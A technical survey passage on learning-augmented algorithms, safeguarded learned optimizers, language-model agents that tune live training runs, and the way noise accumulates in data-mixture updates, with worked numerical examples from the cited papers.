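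Smoothed online optimization is closer to what a training-time controller does. In each round, a decision-maker sees a cost function, chooses a point, and pays the cost at that point plus the distance moved since the last round. Rutten, Christianson and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Online Optimization with Unreliable Predictions*, studied the case where the setting is a single number and each cost function is convex, or bowl-shaped. If a deterministic algorithm has a consistency of 1 + δ, with δ below 0.5, its robustness is at least

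1 / (2δ)

An algorithm that stays within 10 percent of the best cost when predictions are perfect must therefore risk five times the best cost when they are wrong. To stay within 1 percent, it must risk fifty times the best cost. The true factors may be higher, since Rutten and colleagues' algorithm for this case guarantees only a factor of 231 at the 10 percent level.

The conflict is much worse when the costs are not convex, as is typical of neural networks. The robustness bound then grows exponentially as δ shrinks. If the costs also rise slowly away from their lowest points, a consistency of 1.5 can rule out any finite robustness. Blending also becomes unsafe, because a point halfway between the predicted and safe choices may be worse than either.

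For non-convex costs, Rutten and colleagues' algorithm switches between following the predictions and following a safe strategy. It starts with the predictions and keeps a running total of what they cost. It moves to the safe strategy once switching there and back would keep its own total cost within a factor of 1 + δ of the predictions' cost. It returns to the predictions when the safe strategy's running cost is no longer within a set margin of theirs. The algorithm has to know and remember what both strategies would have cost in every round, including the one it did not follow. Rutten and colleagues proved that when costs rise slowly, a broad class of algorithms without memory cannot be both robust and nearly optimal under perfect predictions.

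In some problems, any gain from good predictions comes with an equal loss from bad ones. Brüstle, Cohen and Leonardi (2026), in *Prophet Inequality with Conservative Prediction*, consider someone who sees prizes one at a time and can keep only one. Since this problem is about rewards, ratios are at most 1 and higher is better. They prove that under general predictions, consistency C and robustness R satisfy

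C + R ≤ 1

Suppose the first prize is worth 1, and the second is worth 100 with a probability of 1 percent and otherwise nothing. Choosing with hindsight earns 1.99 on average, while always taking the first prize earns 1, or about half as much. Following correct predictions also earns 1.99, but following predictions that are always reversed earns only 0.01. For every policy in this example, the rewards under correct and reversed predictions add up to 2. Following the prediction half the time and otherwise using the best rule without predictions can guarantee a consistency of 0.75 and a robustness of 0.25.

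The limit is less strict if the prediction of the best prize is never too high. Brüstle and colleagues' method then guarantees the usual one half when predictions are useless and three quarters when they are perfect. Such a prediction can be too low to be informative, but it cannot make someone turn down a good prize to wait for one that does not exist. A proxy that errs in only one known direction may therefore be more useful to a controller than one that can err either way.

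The conflict between exploiting good predictions and guarding against bad ones nearly disappears in some problems. In paging, an algorithm decides which pages of data to remove from a small, fast memory. *Towards Optimal Robustness in Learning-Augmented Paging* (2026) describes a method that is optimal when predictions are perfect and almost matches the best guarantee possible without predictions. This is probably because most mistakes are easy to correct, since the computer can load a removed page again.

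*Asymptotically Robust Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Preemptive FIFO Buffer Management* (2026) reaches a similar result by switching. Its algorithm, which decides which data packets to keep in a queue, follows the predictions until it falls behind a simple greedy baseline or the predictions are too inaccurate. Perfect predictions never trigger the switch, so the protection does not reduce performance when they are right. Under bad predictions, the ratio stays near √3, or about 1.73, on long inputs. This works because the algorithm can calculate how the baseline would have performed on the same packets.

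### Brittleness

Consistency and robustness describe an algorithm's performance only when predictions are perfect or arbitrarily wrong. An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm can improve one of these measures without worsening the other, and the trade-offs these algorithms achieve form a frontier. Even an algorithm on this frontier can be brittle, with its performance dropping to its robustness bound after a tiny prediction error.

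*On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Benomar and Perchet, 2025) gives the example of a person searching along a line for a target whose distance and direction are unknown. Without a prediction, the best deterministic method is to search alternate sides, doubling the distance each time, and the person walks at most nine times the direct distance. A Pareto-optimal method with a prediction arranges the turns so that one falls exactly on the predicted spot. At one setting, the person walks at most three times the direct distance if the prediction is correct (a consistency of 3) and at most nine times however wrong it is (a robustness of 9).

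Suppose the prediction is 1,000 metres to the right. If it is correct, the searcher walks about 3,000 metres. If the target is actually at 1,001 metres, an error of 0.1 percent, the searcher turns back one metre too soon, goes to 2,000 metres left of the start and returns. The searcher then walks about 9,000 metres in all and loses the entire benefit of the prediction.

Benomar and Perchet's solution is to aim a random distance past the predicted spot. At one setting, this raises the guaranteed ratio for a perfect prediction from 3 to 4 and leaves the worst case at 9. If the prediction is 1 percent short, the expected ratio is now at most 4.24. The new method is off the frontier because the original has better consistency and the same robustness, but the new method is far more useful when predictions are usually close and rarely exact.

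The price-threshold algorithm of Benomar and colleagues, described earlier, is both smooth and Pareto-optimal. But Elenter and colleagues proved in 2024 that in one-way trading, where a trader can sell in portions as prices change, every Pareto-optimal algorithm is brittle.

*Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) notes that Pareto-optimal algorithms can differ in smoothness, with none of them best for every error. For example, in ski rental with λ = 0.5 and skis that cost 10, Benomar and Perchet's version can buy on day 15 instead of day 20 after a short forecast, without changing the bounds of 1.5 and 3. If the forecast is 9 days, buying earlier lowers the skier's cost from 29 to 24 when the season lasts 100 days, but raises it from 15 to 24 when the season lasts 15.

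A smoothness guarantee also depends on the measure of prediction error. *Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance* (2026) points out that most analyses rely on an error function chosen for the problem and on assumptions about the predictor that do not always hold. The error in a ski forecast is a number of days, but a training proxy can be noisy, biased or late, and no single scale covers all three.

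### Limiting losses while learning

Two methods from machine learning give similar guarantees to systems that learn from data. The first applies to bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the reward of the one it picks. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, add a default option and require that, at every round t,

total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) · t · μ₀

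where μ₀ is the default's average reward and α is the share the learner can afford to lose. A company that could not afford to lose more than 10 percent of its revenue at any point would set α = 0.1.

The learner keeps a budget, the amount by which the left side exceeds the right. Each use of the default adds αμ₀ to it. The learner finds the option with the highest plausible reward and checks whether the budget would stay above zero even if the rewards of the options it has tried were as low as the evidence allows. If so, it tries that option. Otherwise, it uses the default.

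Suppose μ₀ = 0.5, α = 0.1, and all that is known about an untried option is that its average reward is at least zero. Each use of the default adds 0.05 to the budget, and a trial could reduce it by 0.45, so the learner has to use the default nine times before its first trial. Exploration is slow at first, but successful trials also add to the budget.

With a chosen high probability, the guarantee holds in all rounds at once. For K alternatives, it adds roughly K/(αμ₀) to the loss relative to always using the best option, ignoring a factor that grows slowly with time. Wu, Shariff and colleagues prove that no method can avoid an added loss of this order, so halving α roughly doubles it.

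The method needs a reward measurement after every choice, average rewards that stay constant, and limits on the noise. It can estimate μ₀ as it runs, with little additional lost reward. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the same constraint to choices that depend on the situation.

The second method makes it safer to learn from a fixed dataset when a system cannot experiment further. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) introduces SPIBB, an algorithm that starts with an existing policy, the baseline, and data collected by using it. SPIBB counts how often each action appears in each state of the data. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. It gives the remaining probability to whichever action looks best among those that meet the threshold.

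For example, suppose the baseline goes left 50 percent of the time, goes right 30 percent and waits 20 percent. If the data contain many examples of left and right but only three of waiting, the new policy still waits 20 percent of the time and takes the better of left and right the other 80 percent. The fallback applies separately to each action in each state, so a lack of data in one place does not stop the policy from improving elsewhere.

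SPIBB guarantees with high probability that the new policy is at most ζ worse than the baseline. The margin ζ shrinks roughly with the square root of the threshold, so halving the margin takes about four times as much data. Applying the guarantee requires the baseline's action probabilities, data collected by the baseline, and a limited number of states that recur often enough to be counted.

A useful guarantee can require a huge amount of data. One example is a grid with 25 states, four actions, a maximum return of 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, meaning a reward loses 5 percent of its value with each step of delay. An ordinary learner would need about eight million observations of every action in every state to be 95 percent sure of losing no more than 0.1, according to one of Laroche and colleagues' formulas. SPIBB does not need every action to reach the threshold, but its own theorem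 gives a meaningful guarantee only if the threshold is at least that large.

Laroche and colleagues' experiments used much lower thresholds, such as 10 and 20, so their good results were shown only by testing and are not covered by the guarantee. Across 100,000 simulated datasets on such a grid, ordinary learning sometimes produced disastrous policies, even with a lot of data, because the baseline had tried some actions only once or twice. One variant of SPIBB, which has no formal guarantee, can make rarely seen actions less likely but never more likely. Even the average of its worst 1 percent of runs was better than the baseline. When the baseline was poor, SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets, and ordinary learning did better.

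They also tested a neural-network version of SPIBB on a simulated helicopter. States in this task rarely repeat exactly, so the method counted similar states instead. On average, ordinary learning did worse than the baseline, while SPIBB improved on it. With thresholds of 8 or more, SPIBB also beat the baseline on average over the worst 10 percent of runs.

Later versions relax two of the requirements. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the threshold with a limit on change that tightens as uncertainty grows, much like a reliability weight. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) estimates the baseline from the data when no record of it is available, with little loss of performance.

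### What fails to transfer to neural-network training

These guarantees need information that a single training run does not provide. A conservative bandit needs the default's reward or an estimate of it, and Rutten and colleagues' algorithm needs the running cost of both strategies. Once a controller has changed the learning rate, nobody can observe how the run would have gone without the change. Running the default alongside would show this, but would take about twice the compute. A guard that briefly tests each change before accepting it takes less compute, but it measures only the short-term effect.

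Training does not meet these methods' assumption that results add up across steps. In a bandit problem, the constraint applies to total reward, so high reward early can offset a bad trial later. Training is usually judged by the quality of the final model, which is not a sum of results from each step. The greedy learning-rate controller described earlier always chose the rate with the lowest expected loss at the next step. A budget based on step-by-step losses would have allowed those choices even as they harmed the final model.

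Returning to the default also cannot undo some changes. A skier who buys skis cannot return them, but her loss is limited to a price she knows. The damage from a harmful change to a model's parameters is unknown and may grow as training continues. If a controller switches back to the default schedule, the run continues from the damaged parameters and may end much worse than if it had used the default from the start. Engineers can restore a saved copy of the model, but only if they notice the damage and have a copy from before it began. In SOLAR's stress run, for example, the drift was slow, so there was no obvious point to restore.

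SPIBB's counts are also a poor fit, because a training run does not repeatedly return to the same parameters. A controller would have to group moments that look similar on a few measurements, and the guarantee would not cover errors in that grouping.

Conservative bandits fit better when a team runs many short fine-tuning jobs and measures the final quality of each model. Each job could be one round, with the default schedule as the safe option and the controller as the alternative. The team could add up the results across jobs and discard any bad model before anyone used it. The guarantee would apply to the whole series, so any single job could still fail, and the jobs would have to be similar enough for past results to help predict the next one.

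## Checking a learned optimizer or training agent before accepting its changes

A single training run cannot provide everything those guarantees require, but it can test changes one at a time. The run checks each change a learned component proposes against a standard, then either accepts it or takes a default step. The standard can be strict, such as the loss an ordinary optimizer would reach from the same point, or loose, such as a fixed range of allowed settings. The protection depends on how well the check can tell bad changes from good ones.

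### Why learned optimizers fail on unfamiliar runs

Most optimizers are formulas that people designed. AdamW, a common choice for large models, scales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients. Muon, a newer formula, adjusts the update to a whole matrix of parameters so that a few directions do not dominate it. A learned optimizer replaces the formula with a small neural network that takes inputs such as each parameter's gradient and the gradient's running average, and outputs the change to make. Engineers meta-train the optimizer by having it train many small networks and adjusting it so that those networks' losses fall faster.

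A learned optimizer can fail on any run unlike those in its meta-training. Thérien, Joseph and colleagues found that learned optimizers struggle with networks wider than those used in meta-training. Learned optimizers also struggle with long runs. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, trace this to the fact that each meta-training run usually starts from a new random network, so the optimizer is trained heavily on early steps and little on late ones. Most failures happen late in a run, because an error at one step affects every later step.

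*VeLO* (2022) tried to overcome this with scale. Its optimizer, also called VeLO, was meta-trained on a wide variety of tasks, using about 4,000 TPU-months of computation (a TPU is Google's chip for machine learning). On more than 85 percent of 83 test tasks, a single VeLO run beat the best of 1,000 runs of a standard optimizer with different settings.

VeLO's advantage disappeared on larger models and longer runs. It fell behind well-tuned optimizers above about 500 million parameters. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, its training run was unstable and did worse at each step than a run with an untuned standard optimizer, even though VeLO's batches were four times as large. On a network that predicts the properties of materials, VeLO was far better than the baseline in runs of up to about 150,000 steps, but in runs of 200,000 steps or more its results got worse even in absolute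 terms. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) points out that VeLO must also be given the total number of steps in advance, because it uses the fraction of training remaining to choose its updates.

The best learned optimizers no longer fail in these ways. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) meta-trained an optimizer in only 4.5 GPU-hours, using four sets of images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels and runs of at most 2,000 steps. The optimizer then trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the networks used in meta-training, and outperformed both VeLO and a well-tuned AdamW. In an image-classification run of 50,000 steps, 25 times longer than any meta-training run, it reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps.

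Celo2 probably transfers well because its neural network controls so little. The engineer sets the learning rate and its schedule, and the program rescales every update to a standard size before applying that rate. A bad output can still send an update in the wrong direction, but it cannot cause a huge step. In tests of a simpler version on a small language model, rescaling lowered the validation loss from 3.96 to 3.81. Capping the size of the updates instead raised it to 4.08, so limiting a learned component can also do harm. The full version takes about 1.3 times as long to run as Adam and needs more memory.

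ELO, the method of Huang and colleagues, saves the network at the point of lowest loss in one practice run and starts about 80 percent of later runs from a saved point, so the learned optimizer gets more training on the late steps. This change alone made meta-training unstable, so ELO begins by following a trusted optimizer such as AdamW or Muon, then gradually gives the learned optimizer a larger share of each step. Meta-training takes less than seven GPU-hours. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, for two types of network.

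| Optimizer | ResNet-50 (%) | Vision transformer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.8 | 74.0 |
| Simple learned optimizer | 65.3 | 32.1 |
| Simple learned optimizer with ELO | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Celo2 | 75.8 | 75.9 |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.1 | 76.4 |

ELO rescued the simple optimizer but added at most about half a point to Celo2. The learned optimizers also needed stronger random changes to the training images than AdamW did, because they overfitted at AdamW's best setting. On language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, Celo2 with ELO beat AdamW and Muon, but Muon was best at 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers still transfer less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones. Neither Celo2 nor ELO checks its updates during the final run, so a task that is too unfamiliar could still cause damage.

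### Two ways to check an update

Heaton, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization*, check whether a proposed point looks close to a solution. Their method, Safeguarded L2O (short for "learning to optimize"), uses a fallback operator T, which gives the point an ordinary optimizer would move to next. For gradient descent with learning rate λ, this is

T(x) = x − λ · ∇f(x)

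where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the loss f at x. The distance between x and T(x) is called the residual. It is zero at a solution, because an ordinary optimizer would have no reason to move. Each step of the method works as follows:

1. The learned optimizer proposes a new point y.
2. The program calculates the residual at y, which is the distance ‖y − T(y)‖.
3. If this is at most α times a reference value R, the run moves to y. The factor α is below 1, and was 0.99 in one of the experiments.
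4. Otherwise, the run discards y and takes the ordinary step from its current point, to T(x).
5. If the residual at the new point is at most αR, the program updates R.

The first value of R is the residual at the starting point. Heaton and colleagues give five rules for updating it, such as using the latest residual that passed or an average of several. They deliberately let R lag behind the run's progress, because a good learned optimizer may produce worse results for a few steps on the way to a better one. In one test on data unlike the optimizer's training data, the safeguard intervened only at steps 2, 7 and 12.

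*A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers* (Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl, 2022) presents Loss-Guarded L2O, which compares losses directly. From the current parameters x, the learned optimizer proposes y and gradient descent proposes z = T(x). Training continues from y if its loss f(y) is lower than f(z), and from z otherwise.

For neural networks, they make this comparison after ten steps instead of after every step. Both optimizers start from the same parameters and take the ten steps on the same minibatches (small random batches of data). The program then measures the average loss of each result on ten new minibatches and keeps the result with the lower loss. They wait ten steps because their learned optimizer starts by exploring, which raises the loss considerably before it falls. A check after one step would have rejected this exploration, and the optimizer did not work without exploring.

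*Learning to optimize by multi-gradient for multi-objective optimization* (2023) extends the loss check to several objectives. The method compares the largest change in any objective under the learned update, counting decreases as negative, with the largest change under a fallback that is known to converge. If the learned update lowers one loss by 5 but raises another by 1, its largest change is +1. If the fallback lowers both losses by 0.5, its largest change is −0.5, so the method uses the fallback even though the learned update lowers the total loss more.

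### An accepted step and a rejected one

Suppose the loss is f(x) = x²/2, which has gradient x and its minimum at zero. The run is at x = 10, where the loss is 50. The fallback is gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.2, so one fallback step moves x to 8, where the loss is 32. The residual is 0.2 times the distance from zero. It starts at 2, so with α = 0.9 the residual test accepts any point whose residual is at most 1.8.

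| Proposed point | Residual | Loss | Safeguarded L2O | Loss-Guarded L2O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 4.5 | Accept | Accept |
| −12 | 2.4 | 72 | Reject, move to 8 | Reject, move to 8 |
| 8.5 | 1.7 | 36.1 | Accept | Reject, move to 8 |

Both methods accept the jump to 3 and reject the overshoot to −12. They differ on 8.5, which improves on 10, but by less than the ordinary step does.

The difference grows at the next step. Suppose the run has moved to 3, and Safeguarded L2O multiplies R by 0.9 after each success. R falls from 2 to 1.8, so the new limit is 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62. Safeguarded L2O would then accept any point within 8.1 of zero, including some where the loss is seven times as high as at 3. Loss-Guarded L2O would accept only a point within 2.4 of zero, which is where the ordinary step would land. The rule for updating R can therefore matter as much as the test. If R instead became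 the latest residual, 0.6, the limit would be 0.54, and Safeguarded L2O would accept only points within 2.7 of zero.

### What the convergence proofs assume

Heaton and colleagues prove that the run's distance from the set of solutions shrinks to zero. Their proof requires a convex problem that has a solution, and a fallback that stays still only at solutions. The fallback must also be "averaged", meaning that each step lands on a weighted average of the current point and the result of an update that never moves two points further apart. Gradient descent is averaged if the learning rate is small enough and the slope of the loss does not change too abruptly. The residual must grow without limit far from the solutions, and R must shrink to zero if proposals keep passing the test forever. All five update rules shrink R in this way.

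The proof has two cases. If the learned optimizer passes the test infinitely often, the limit shrinks to zero and forces the residuals to zero too. If it passes only finitely many times, the run eventually uses only ordinary steps, which converge on their own. The theorem does not establish how long convergence takes in either case.

Vítků and colleagues assume that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere, and that its curvature never exceeds a limit L. If the program measures losses exactly, each new point x′ satisfies

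f(x′) ≤ f(x) − λ · (1 − λL/2) · ‖∇f(x)‖²

An ordinary gradient step guarantees this decrease, and the learned optimizer can replace that step only if it does better. Training therefore converges with a constant learning rate below 2/L. The printed theorem also requires the rate to be below twice the minimum curvature, but this condition seems to come from an inverted factor in the proof and is unnecessary. With minibatches, the proof also assumes that the gradient is right on average, its noise is limited and the learning rate decays.

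Neural-network losses are not convex, so neither theorem covers ordinary model training. The inequality above still holds for a smooth loss, so a run with exact loss checks would approach a point where the gradient is zero, though that point could be a poor solution. The residual test has a more serious problem. Its residual is the learning rate times the size of the gradient, so without convexity, a flat region with a high loss can pass the test.

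This may help explain why Safeguarded L2O did badly in the experiments of Vítků and colleagues. They meta-trained a learned optimizer on a tiny network that recognises handwritten digits, then used it on convolutional networks, a different type designed for images. Both the unguarded optimizer and Safeguarded L2O diverged on all three image datasets. The researchers searched for settings that would stop Safeguarded L2O from diverging but found none. Loss-Guarded L2O switched to the fallback and performed about as well as plain gradient descent.

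On the task used in meta-training, the learned optimizer was fastest for about 1,000 steps, and then its loss began to rise. The loss guard switched optimizers at about the right time. On another small problem, alternating between the two optimizers eventually gave a much lower loss than using either alone.

### When the check itself goes wrong

A loss measured on a few minibatches is noisy. Suppose the fallback's true loss is lower by 0.01, and the measured difference varies between minibatches with a standard deviation of 0.05. Averaging over ten minibatches reduces the standard deviation to 0.05/√10, or about 0.016. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the guard then picks the wrong optimizer about 26 percent of the time. Late in training the two losses may differ by only 0.001, which raises the error rate to 47 percent. Reducing it to about 2 percent would take 10,000 minibatches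 per check.

Choosing the worse of two nearly equal results does little harm once, but if the learned optimizer is slightly worse each time, repeated mistakes can gradually worsen the run. Vítků and colleagues saw signs of this on a simple dataset, where the guarded run's loss started to rise after about 20,000 steps. Using more minibatches fixed it, and they suggest increasing the number automatically when the two results become hard to separate. Another option is to accept the learned result only if it is better by more than the noise, for example by two standard errors. An uninformative comparison would then lead to the default, rather than to a random choice as under their rule.

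Using more minibatches cannot correct a check that measures the wrong quantity. A comparison after ten steps favors quick progress, so it has the same bias as the greedy learning-rate controller described earlier. It could also reject a learned optimizer, such as VeLO, that is designed to reach a low loss at the end of training. VeLO's loss drops sharply just before its scheduled last step, so a guard that checked it every ten steps might replace VeLO long before that drop.

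Running two optimizers also takes more compute. Computing a gradient takes roughly three times as much work as measuring a loss. For every ten steps that the run keeps, Loss-Guarded L2O computes about 20 gradients and 20 losses, while an unguarded optimizer computes 10 gradients. Loss-Guarded L2O therefore uses about 2.7 times the compute, although its two optimizers can work in parallel to save time. Vítků and colleagues plot their results by step, so their plots don't show the extra compute. Safeguarded L2O needs one extra gradient per proposal and cannot start computing it until the learned optimizer has finished.

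The choice of fallback also matters. In many of these experiments, plain Adam eventually beat the guarded optimizer, which fell back to basic gradient descent. Switching the fallback to Adam considerably improved the guarded optimizer in the one experiment that tried it. But the guarded optimizer keeps its convergence guarantee only if the fallback has one too.

A fallback step may also leave the learned optimizer unable to continue. Learned optimizers keep running averages and other internal records, and they are trained on runs that they control from the start. *VeLO* reports that the loss jumped immediately when VeLO took over a network that another optimizer had partly trained. Continuing VeLO's own runs past their planned end was also difficult. Across 620 tasks, simply carrying on was the worst of the methods tried in 52 percent of cases. Restarting VeLO's internal records often caused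 a large spike in the loss, followed by a slow, partial recovery. Such a spike would lead a guard to reject the learned optimizer again, so one fallback could shut it out for the rest of the run.

In *Continually Adapting Optimizers Improve Meta-Generalization*, Wang, Kirsch and colleagues use Meta Guard to keep adapting the learned optimizer to the current problem during training, with the aim of keeping it useful after the run has taken fallback steps. They report that Meta Guard outperformed the other methods they tested. But because the learned optimizer keeps changing, evidence from an early check may soon be out of date.

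### Language-model agents that adjust a live run

A language model acting as the controller changes settings such as the learning rate, while an ordinary optimizer still updates the parameters. The controller's changes take effect over hundreds or thousands of steps. Comparing each one with the default would require a long second run, so most systems check something easier.

The telemetry (regular measurements) that the AI Training Manager of Rao and Advani receives includes the current settings, recent test results, progress through the run and a record of earlier decisions. One language model, GPT-5.4, interprets the telemetry and either chooses a change or leaves the settings alone. It also predicts what the change will do. A smaller model converts the decision into a fixed format, and a program checks that:

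- the setting is one that the manager may change
- the new value is inside a permitted range
- the change from the current value is not too large for one step
- any special conditions are met, such as a sustained decline before a return to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model)

If the output is invalid, the smaller model gets one more try. If that also fails, the settings stay as they are. Training continues while the manager works, and the program discards any answer that arrives too late.

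These limits make a single mistake less damaging, but the program does not check whether the diagnosis is right or the change will help. The default is also weaker than in Loss-Guarded L2O. When the program rejects a change, the run keeps its current settings, which may already include a harmful change from an earlier step. Restoring a checkpoint brings back the old parameters but keeps the current settings. Rao and Advani chose this to avoid bringing back the settings that caused the problem, but it also preserves any mistakes the manager has made since the checkpoint.

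The manager was tested on three runs deliberately set up to fail. In the experiment with 2,000 short stories, it increased regularisation (methods that discourage memorising) and lowered the learning rate. The final validation loss was 0.900, compared with 1.971 without the manager, though a model trained on ten times as many stories still did better.

The other two used the simulated robot arm, with opposite faults. One run explored too much and had too small a penalty for collisions, and the other was too cautious to learn well. The manager improved both:

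| Faulty run | Safe success without the manager | With the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Too aggressive | 0.121 | 0.764 |
| Too cautious | 0.413 | 0.705 |

A healthy run scored 0.695. The gains were large compared with the variation between the three seeds. Using the same instructions for both faults, the manager cut the policy's learning rate from 0.003 to below 0.001 in the aggressive runs and raised it from 0.00003 to at least 0.0002 in the cautious ones.

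The manager's predictions came fully true for 64 of its 86 changes to the robot runs and partly true for another 21. This doesn't establish that the changes helped, because the predicted improvements might have happened without them. Rao and Advani did not compare the manager with a simple rule written for each fault, though they say that stopping early and keeping the best checkpoint could have prevented much of the overfitting.

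All three faults left clear signs in the telemetry, such as a collision rate above 80 percent or a rising validation loss. Rao and Advani did not test a fault whose cause was hidden. If a broken sensor caused the collisions, the logs might look much like those of a robot that was exploring too much. The manager could then keep reducing exploration, and the program would approve each reduction within its limits. The manager also can't fix a problem if the right setting is not on its list.

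In *Interactive Training*, Zhang, Lu and Deng (2025) tested a simpler agent. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, with a constant learning rate of 0.005, 500 times the starting rate in their normal setup. OpenAI's o4-mini read the history of losses and learning rates, then chose to double, halve or keep the rate. It cut the rate repeatedly, and training recovered. Undoing a 500-fold error takes about nine halvings.

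The experiment compared the agent with a run that kept the bad learning rate, not with one that used a good schedule, so it shows only that the agent can correct a severe and obvious mistake. Zhang, Lu and Deng instructed the agent to adjust the learning rate, which was the only thing wrong, and did not test other causes of high loss. If damaged data had raised the loss, the agent could still have changed only the rate. It could only double or halve the rate at each step, but ten mistaken doublings in a row would multiply the rate by 1,024, and Zhang, Lu and Deng describe no overall limit or test that would reject such a series. The system can restore a checkpoint, but the agent did not have that option in this experiment.

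### Searching over checkpoints

The LLMZero system, described in *LLMZERO* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), makes bad changes easier to undo. It divides reinforcement learning into phases and saves checkpoints during training. A language model analyzes the logs and graphs from one phase, then proposes new settings and a checkpoint to resume from. Each proposal starts a new branch, and the final model comes from the branch with the highest validation score. A bad change wastes compute, but the search can discard the damaged parameters as well as the settings.

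A second agent checks each phase every 15 minutes and stops any that seem unlikely to beat the best result so far. It stopped 62 percent of phases early. Such a check could reject phases that improve slowly at first, but in a test on music-theory questions, accuracy was about the same with early stopping (82.2 percent) as without it (82.8 percent), and the search was more than three times as efficient.

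LLMZero scored 82.2 percent on that task, compared with 65.8 for a standard recipe and 74.4 for random search with a similar amount of compute. On chemistry, its lead over random search was only 1.1 points, too small to rule out chance. In the music-theory search, the system also recovered from a mistake. The agent tightened several settings at once, and the validation score fell from 70.0 to 67.2 percent. It then concluded from the logs that the limits were too strict and loosened them, and the score rose to 83.0.

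Fang and colleagues came closer than the others to testing what happens when the cause is not evident from the logs. In one experiment, they gave the agents only the reward, without measurements such as gradient size, KL divergence and answer length. They also gave the full logs to less capable language models. These tests used a model with 600 million parameters and 200 test questions.

| Set-up | Validation accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
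|---|---|---|
| Default training, no search | 52.0 | 44.0 |
| LLMZero with Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.5 | 61.5 |
| The same, with rewards only | 56.0 | 49.5 |
| LLMZero with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5 | 55.5 |
| LLMZero with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.0 | 39.5 |

Removing the diagnostic measurements lowered the system's score by 12 points and eliminated most of its lead over default training. The remaining lead of 5.5 points could be due to chance, because the test had only 200 questions. Performance seems to have fallen back towards the default without dropping below it, but the experiment did not test false information, and an agent with misleading logs might do worse.

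Agents can also misread accurate logs. Fang and colleagues found that language models often confuse two measurements with similar names, one for how often training limits a policy update and the other for how often answers reach the maximum length. The researchers had to add explanations to the agents' instructions. Changing the settings cannot fix some problems. On nine types of chemistry question, every method scored zero because the model could not produce valid answers for training to reinforce, whatever the settings.

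The validation score can mislead the search too. On general science questions, one change made the model's answers lose their variety. Accuracy on the separate test questions fell, but the validation score rose slightly, so the search kept the branch. A later phase recovered much of the lost accuracy, but test accuracy stayed below its earlier peak.

LLMZero forces some branches of its search to start again from the original model, so that poor default settings don't limit the whole search. When Fang and colleagues deliberately made the default KL penalty ten times too strong, the best branch from that starting point reached 51.5 percent, while a branch that restarted from the original model reached 56.1 percent.

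The result with Haiku suggests a simpler safeguard, which is to include the complete default run among the search's candidates. Haiku's test score was 4.5 points below default training, a gap that chance could explain, but its best validation score was also lower, at 49.0 percent against 52.0 for the default. With the default included, choosing by validation score would have selected it.

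## Choosing the data mixture when the scores are noise

Engineers pretrain a language model on several groups of text, such as code, books, scientific papers and web pages. The data mixture is each group's share of the training. A controller can set these shares using the loss on each group, the gradients each group produces, or experiments on small proxy models, which take less compute to train than the full model. Reinforcement learning involves a similar choice among practice tasks.

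The simplest default is uniform sampling, which gives every group the same share. Proportional sampling, another common default, sets each group's share by how much text it contains. In their survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe both as strong baselines that add almost no compute and behave predictably.

### The multiplicative update

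Three well-known methods, DoReMi, DoGE and Skill-It, all change the shares in the same way. In each round, the share of group j becomes

p_j(t+1) = p_j(t) · exp(η · s_j) / Z

where s_j is the group's score, η is the step size and Z makes the shares add up to one. Suppose two groups each have a share of 50 percent, their scores are 2 and 0, and η is 0.1. The update multiplies the first group's share by e^0.2, or about 1.22, and after rescaling the shares are 55 and 45 percent.

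The methods differ in how they calculate the score:

- DoReMi first trains a reference model with uniform sampling. A group's score is how far the current model's loss on it exceeds the reference model's, or zero if it does not.
- DoGE measures how well the gradient from a group lines up with the gradients that would lower the validation loss on all groups.
- Skill-It trains on each group alone in advance and records how much every group's loss falls. It weights these effects by the current losses.

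DoReMi and DoGE update the data shares in a preliminary run, then train the final model on the average of those shares. Skill-It updates the shares during the final run.

Online Data Mixing treats the groups as options in a bandit problem. It keeps a moving average of each group's loss divided by the group's share. It favors groups where this average is high, but guarantees every group a minimum share. A high loss can mean that the model still has a lot to learn from a group, or only that the text is hard to predict.

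### How noise accumulates

The multiplicative update never forgets a score. After T rounds, the shares of two groups satisfy

log(p₁/p₂) = starting value + η · (sum of s₁ − s₂ over all T rounds)

Suppose two groups start with equal shares and their scores are pure noise, independent of each other and with a variance of 1. The difference between two scores has a variance of 2, so the sum of the differences over 400 rounds has a variance of 800. With η = 0.1, the log ratio of the shares has a variance of 0.01 × 800 = 8 and a standard deviation of about 2.8. At one standard deviation from even, one share is about 17 times the other, or roughly 94 percent to 6 percent. Only about one run in five would end with both shares between a third and two thirds, although nothing in the scores justified any change.

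The standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so a run four times as long doubles it. A constant error builds up faster. If one group's score is always 0.1 too high, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, the log ratio shifts by 4 over 400 rounds, which multiplies the ratio by about 55. A smaller step size slows both kinds of drift but also slows the response to real differences. Averaging the shares over the run, as DoReMi and DoGE do, reduces the drift but doesn't eliminate it.

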